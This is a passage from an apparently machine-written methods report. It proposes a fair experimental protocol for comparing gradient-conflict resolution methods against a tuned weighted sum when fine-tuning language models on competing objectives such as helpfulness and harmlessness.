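Research on ordinary optimizers has already dealt with a similar problem. Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that a benchmark should measure both how good an optimizer can be and how hard its good settings are to find. They train a library of models with randomly drawn settings, simulate many searches that each draw $B$ models from the library, and average the best result. If the library has $n$ scores, sorted from worst to best as $v_{(1)},\dots,v_{(n)}$, the average has an exact formula:

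$$\mathbb E[\text{best of }B]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac in\right)^{B}-\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^{B}\right].$$

The bracketed expression is the probability that the run ranked $i$ is the best of $B$ draws with replacement. Plotting this average against $B$ shows the expected quality at every budget.

The number of runs is a poor unit here because adaptive runs take more compute. S and colleagues counted runs in their main analysis, but found that measuring time instead led to the same conclusions for the optimizers they compared. When a method computes separate gradients, the choice of unit can change how the methods rank. In an invented example, a weighted-sum run scores 10 with probability 0.2 and 4 otherwise. An adaptive run scores 8 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, and takes twice as much compute.

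| Compute, in weighted-sum runs | Weighted sum, expected best | Adaptive method, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.16 | 6.40 |
| 4 | 7.54 | 7.36 |
| 8 | 8.99 | 7.90 |
| 16 | 9.83 | 8.00 |

The adaptive method is better for a developer with enough compute for two runs, but the weighted sum is better with enough for four or more. If the results were plotted against the number of runs instead of compute, the adaptive method would still appear to lead at four runs, by 7.90 to 7.54. A paper would miss the change in ranking if it reported only the best result, which favors the weighted sum, or compared only single runs, which favor the adaptive method.

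*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), another optimizer benchmark, tests several fixed budgets, the smallest being a single run. That budget matches the defenders' claim, and every method would have to use default settings chosen on other datasets. At the largest budget, the benchmark adds 25 runs from a narrower range of settings, based on the best 20% of runs at the medium budget. A search over loss weights could use the same two stages.

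### Step 1: choose data and models

The datasets should differ in how much their objectives conflict. To measure this before training, experimenters need only the share of pairs with opposite labels, the ratio of gradient lengths, and the noise-corrected cosine between gradients on large batches. At least one dataset should have three or more objectives, because two objectives with equally long gradients would leave little to test.

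The Reddit summaries would allow a controlled version of this comparison. About 37,000 of their pairs have matching labels for quality and conciseness, and about 56,000 have opposite labels. Researchers could draw training sets of 37,000 pairs in which 0%, 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the pairs have opposite labels.

Researchers could check their code by running the two extremes. When 0% of pairs have opposite labels, both objectives have the same loss, so every method follows the same direction and only the step length can differ. At 100%, with both objectives computed on the same pairs, the initial gradients cancel and neither MGDA nor PCGrad should move. Any advantage from resolving conflict would have to appear between these extremes. But choosing pairs by agreement also changes other properties of the pairs, so researchers should repeat the test on data with naturally different amounts of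 conflict. HH-RLHF would be useful because training on either of its objectives hurt the other even though no pairs had opposite labels.

Testing two model families and two sizes would show whether a result generalises. At least one model should be a base model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, because Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute their small gains partly to starting from instruction-tuned models that had little room to improve.

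All methods should use the same batch size. On DomainNet, Royer and colleagues found that the variance in the share of conflicting gradients was about six times as large when they changed the batch size or learning rate as when they changed the model's width. If separate gradients do not fit in memory, the experimenters should accumulate each objective's gradient over the full batch before combining them, because shrinking the batch would change the method under test.

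### Step 2: give every method the same search

Each method gets the same total compute for random search. If the budget equals 60 weighted-sum runs, a method that uses 1.7 times as much compute per run gets about 35. For each run, the search samples a learning rate, a value of $\beta$ and any settings specific to the method. It also samples loss weights for the weighted sum and for any adaptive method that accepts them. Failed runs count towards the budget.

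The ranges searched for each setting matter almost as much as the number of runs. S and colleagues treat the distribution a search draws settings from as part of the optimizer, and argue that the optimizer's designers should specify it. In this comparison, the designers of each conflict resolution method would publish their ranges before the experiment starts, and supporters of scalarization would do the same for the weighted sum, so that nobody could narrow a range after seeing which settings work on the test problem.

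Some methods need more than one entry in the comparison because they can be tuned to different degrees. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* points out that Adam with only its learning rate tuned is easy to use but limited, while Adam with four tuned settings is more powerful but harder to tune. CAGrad-Clip has the same tradeoff between fixing $c$ at 0.4 and tuning it.

The second version also contains the weighted sum as a special case, at $c=0$. S and colleagues discuss a study which concluded that, with enough tuning, a general optimizer should never do worse than one of its special cases. With an unlimited tuning budget, CAGrad-Clip therefore cannot do worse than the weighted sum. A small lead for CAGrad-Clip at the largest budget would be weak evidence that it is better, unless the best value of $c$ were clearly above zero and the lead persisted in new runs.

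The experimenters would split the data into training, validation and test sets, choose settings and checkpoints on the validation set, and use the test set once. Every method should have the same number of checkpoints to choose from, because a method with more checkpoints has more chances to get a high score by luck. A reward model can rank the validation responses with little compute, but a different judge should score the test responses. The experimenters must also evaluate each selected model on all objectives at a single checkpoint, since a developer can deploy only one.

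The comparison should also include Tchebycheff scalarization and GroupDRO. Both adapt to the losses without comparing gradients, so they would show whether any benefit from adapting requires separate gradients.

### Step 3: compare whole fronts and matched trade-offs

Hypervolume summarises a front in one number. For two losses, each model dominates a rectangle between its own losses and a fixed reference point. The hypervolume is the area these rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. For example, in the hypothetical case from the start of this report, a tuned weighted sum produced M2 and M3, with losses of (0.50, 0.62) and (0.58, 0.55), and a conflict resolution method produced M4, with losses of (0.54, 0.57).

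| Models | Hypervolume, reference (0.70, 0.70) | Hypervolume, reference (0.70, 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.0180 | 0.0060 |
| M4 | 0.0208 | 0.0048 |
| M2 and M3 | 0.0244 | 0.0060 |
| M2, M3 and M4 | 0.0264 | 0.0072 |

M4 beats M3 with the first reference point and loses with the second. M2 contributes nothing with the second, because its harmlessness loss is worse than the reference. The experimenters should therefore fix the reference point in advance and make it worse than any model they would consider using. Multiplying one objective by a constant does not affect the ranking if the reference point is scaled the same way.

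More models also mean more hypervolume. Adding M4 to the weighted-sum models raises the total from 0.0244 to 0.0264, but so would adding another weighted-sum model with the same losses. Comparing sets at equal compute keeps a method from gaining an advantage just by having more runs. Because scores are noisy, a front built from the best test scores will also include lucky ones. Choosing the front's models on validation data, then calculating the hypervolume from their test scores, solves this problem.

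The formula for the best of $B$ runs does not apply to hypervolume, which depends on how the models complement each other. Researchers can instead draw many random sets of runs from the library, calculate the hypervolume of each set, and average the results at each compute budget to plot expected hypervolume against compute.

A developer needs one model, so the comparison should also cover specific trade-offs. One way is to weight helpfulness by $u$ and harmlessness by $1-u$ in the final evaluation, then find each method's best model for every $u$. In the example, M4 has the lowest weighted loss when $u$ is between 0.33 and 0.56, M3 is best below that range, and M2 is best above it. A claim that M4 is better on average would therefore be true only for some developers.

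Developers with a firm safety requirement can instead set a limit on one objective. If the harmlessness loss must be at most 0.58, M3 and M4 qualify, and M4 has the lower helpfulness loss. Both comparisons match outcomes rather than training weights, because two methods trained with the same helpfulness weight, such as 0.8, can reach different points on the front.

### Step 4: add controls that isolate the cause

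A gain over the weighted sum would have several possible explanations. Each control below keeps one feature of the adaptive method but does not respond to gradient conflict.

| Control | If it matches the adaptive method |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights equal to the adaptive method's average effective weights | The gain came from better weights |
| Random weights with the same average and spread | Noise in the weights may have helped |
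| The adaptive method's recorded weights, replayed in a new run | Changing the weights over time may help, but reacting to the current gradients does not |
| Fixed-weight update rescaled to the adaptive method's length at each step | Step length explains the gain |
| Weighted sum of gradients scaled to unit length | Equalising the objectives' influence explains the gain |

For the first control, let $a_i(t)$ be the coefficient on objective $i$'s gradient at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ the learning rate. The average weight is

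$$\bar w_i=\frac{\sum_t\eta_t\,a_i(t)\,/\sum_j a_j(t)}{\sum_t\eta_t}.$$

Weighting by the learning rate matters if the rate falls during training, because the last steps then change the model little. Royer and colleagues caution that effective weights are hard to transfer between runs because they depend on training length, batch size and gradient clipping. The control run should therefore use the same settings for these as the adaptive run. It should still get its own search over learning rates, or it would be another poorly tuned baseline.

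Kurin and colleagues drew random weights from Dirichlet and normal distributions to test random weighting as a method in its own right. In this control, the weights should have mean $\bar w$, so that comparing it with the first control isolates the effect of noise. If fixed weights perform just as well, the noise is unnecessary.

The rescaled control computes the adaptive method's update $d$ at each step but uses only its length. If $g_{\bar w}$ is the gradient of the weighted sum with weights $\bar w$, the control uses $g_{\bar w}\,\|d\|/\|g_{\bar w}\|$ at the adaptive method's learning rate. This takes too much compute to be a useful training method, but it tests whether the varying step lengths matter after Adam processes them.

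The last control is especially important for GAPO and MGDA-Normalised, but it is informative only on datasets with three or more objectives. With two objectives, the control and these methods are the same algorithm up to the step length.

Suppose equal weights score 10, the averaged fixed weights score 13 and the adaptive method scores 14. Three of the four points gained over equal weights would come from better weights. The last point could come from adaptation, noise or step length, and the other controls would help tell these apart. An adaptive method could still be useful for finding weights, even if resolving conflict at each step contributed nothing.

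### Step 5: check the judge and the length of responses

A language model used as a judge may favour the response it sees first. Vári-Kakas and colleagues randomised the order, which turns this bias into noise. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the two verdicts also removes much of the noise, but requires twice as many judge calls. The judge should answer a separate question for each objective, because a single verdict depends on how the judge weighs the objectives. A second judge from another developer would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

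Human raters can check a sample of the judge's verdicts. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of the net win rate is about 4 points, which is too large to rank the methods. But if people agree with the judge on 80% of cases, the standard error of the agreement rate is under 2 points. Comparing this rate across methods is more useful, since a judge that errs equally for all of them distorts the ranking less than one that favours a particular style.

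Response length needs its own test. If the judge prefers long answers, a method can gain simply by making the model more verbose. For each prompt $j$, let $D_j$ be the difference between two methods' scores and $\Delta L_j$ the difference in the length of their responses. Researchers can fit

$$D_j=a+b\,\Delta L_j+\text{error},$$

where $a$ estimates the gap at equal length. If one method leads by 3 points with responses 40 tokens longer, and each extra token is worth 0.05 points, the gap at equal length is 1 point. Both figures belong in the results, because a longer answer may be more helpful for good reasons.

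The share of responses that reach the length limit also matters, because an answer may lose only because it was cut off. Vári-Kakas and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Finally, the experimenters should report each model's KL divergence from the reference model and its scores on general capability tests, to show whether a method wins only by staying closer to the reference.

### Step 6: use enough prompts and enough training runs

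The main statistical test should compare the two methods directly on the same prompts, for example with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws prompts with replacement and recalculates the gap between them. Vári-Kakas and colleagues could have run this test on MGDA-Decoupled and equal weights without any new responses or judgements.

To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of prompts must be about

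$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s_D^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired difference. The variance of 0.94 calculated earlier for MGDA-Decoupled's scores gives a standard deviation of 0.97. If both methods' scores have this standard deviation and a correlation of $r$, then $s_D=0.97\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which is 0.97 when $r=0.5$.

| Correlation between scores | Prompts to detect 1 point | Prompts to detect 3 points |
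|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 111,000 | 12,300 |
| 0.5 | 74,000 | 8,200 |
| 0.75 | 37,000 | 4,100 |

The correlation is unknown in advance, so a pilot study should estimate it. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 1-point difference would take more prompts than the 64,000 in UltraFeedback. A test with the 15,000 prompts that Vári-Kakas and colleagues used can reliably detect a difference of about 2.2 points or more. If the true advantage of MGDA-Decoupled on Gemma were the 1.2 points they observed, a test of this size would find it significant only about a third of the time.

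Sampling several responses per prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. If half of the variance in $D_j$ comes from sampling and judging the responses, averaging four responses per method reduces the total variance by 37.5%. Detecting a 1-point difference then takes about 46,000 prompts instead of 74,000, although the number of responses rises to 184,000 per method.

More prompts do not reduce variation between training runs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a method's score across training seeds and each method has $k$ runs, this variation adds $2\sigma^2/k$ to the variance of the gap between two methods' average scores. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, detecting a 1-point difference takes at least 16 runs per method, even with unlimited prompts. Five runs per method and 15,000 prompts would be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points. The number of runs needed depends on $\sigma$,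 which the pilot study should also estimate.

A target of 3 points is therefore practical, but a target of 1 point would require many more prompts. The experimenters should also name one main comparison in advance, because testing six adaptive methods against the weighted sum with a Bonferroni correction would require about 54% more prompts.

Rerunning the selected settings with new seeds captures only part of the uncertainty, because a repeated search could also select different settings. Resampling searches from the library of runs estimates the variation due to selection. The most convincing check of the whole pipeline would be an independent search by a group with no stake in the result.

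### Which results would favour each side?

The experimenters should write down their decision rules before training. They could reasonably treat 3 points of net win rate as the smallest difference worth acting on, and use pilot runs to set a similar threshold for hypervolume.

The stronger claim, that gradient conflict resolution moves the Pareto front, would hold if, at the largest budget, the method achieved a clearly higher hypervolume than the tuned weighted sum, led it by at least 3 points at several matched trade-offs, and outperformed every control. The lead should also appear on more than one dataset and model family. A larger lead on data with more measured conflict would support the proposed mechanism, though opposite labels leave less room for any method to improve both objectives.

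A conflict resolution method would support the weaker claim, that it is more convenient, if it led at small budgets and the weighted sum caught up later. The useful result would then be the budget at which the weighted sum catches up. A lead that lasts until the weighted sum has had 40 runs would help far more developers than one that ends after three. If the method doesn't accept user weights, the single trade-off it reaches must also be close to the one specified in advance.

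The tuned weighted sum would win if it matched or beat the adaptive methods at every budget, including a single run with default weights. A tie would require the 95% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely between −3 and 3 points; failing to find a significant difference would not be enough. With 15,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the interval extends about 1.6 points either way before accounting for variation between seeds, so a test of this size could establish a tie. An interval that includes both zero and 3 points would leave the question unsettled.

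Some outcomes would favour neither side as usually described. If fixed weights set to the adaptive method's averages matched the method itself, developers could find the weights with one adaptive run and use ordinary training afterwards. If normalised gradients matched it, balancing gradient lengths would be enough. If GroupDRO matched it, developers could adapt to the losses without computing separate gradients.

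### A smaller first experiment

The full protocol would take hundreds of training runs for each dataset and model. A smaller experiment could test the strongest existing claim, that CAGrad-Clip produces a better Pareto front than the weighted sum. Setting $c=0$ in Chen and colleagues' released code gives the weighted-sum baseline with everything else unchanged.

Researchers could train one model on the Reddit summaries with both the weighted sum and CAGrad-Clip, using the original five weights and five learning rates and keeping $c$ at 0.4, for 25 runs per method. They could then take the models that lie on each method's validation front, retrain them with five new seeds, and score newly generated summaries for quality and conciseness. Equal run counts would slightly favour CAGrad-Clip because its runs use more compute, so a win for the weighted sum would be stronger evidence than if both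 methods had equal compute.

If CAGrad-Clip's lead disappeared once each method had its own learning rate, the default settings would probably explain the published result on that task. If the lead remained, the next step would be to run the fixed-weight and matched-length controls, and then to test a second dataset.
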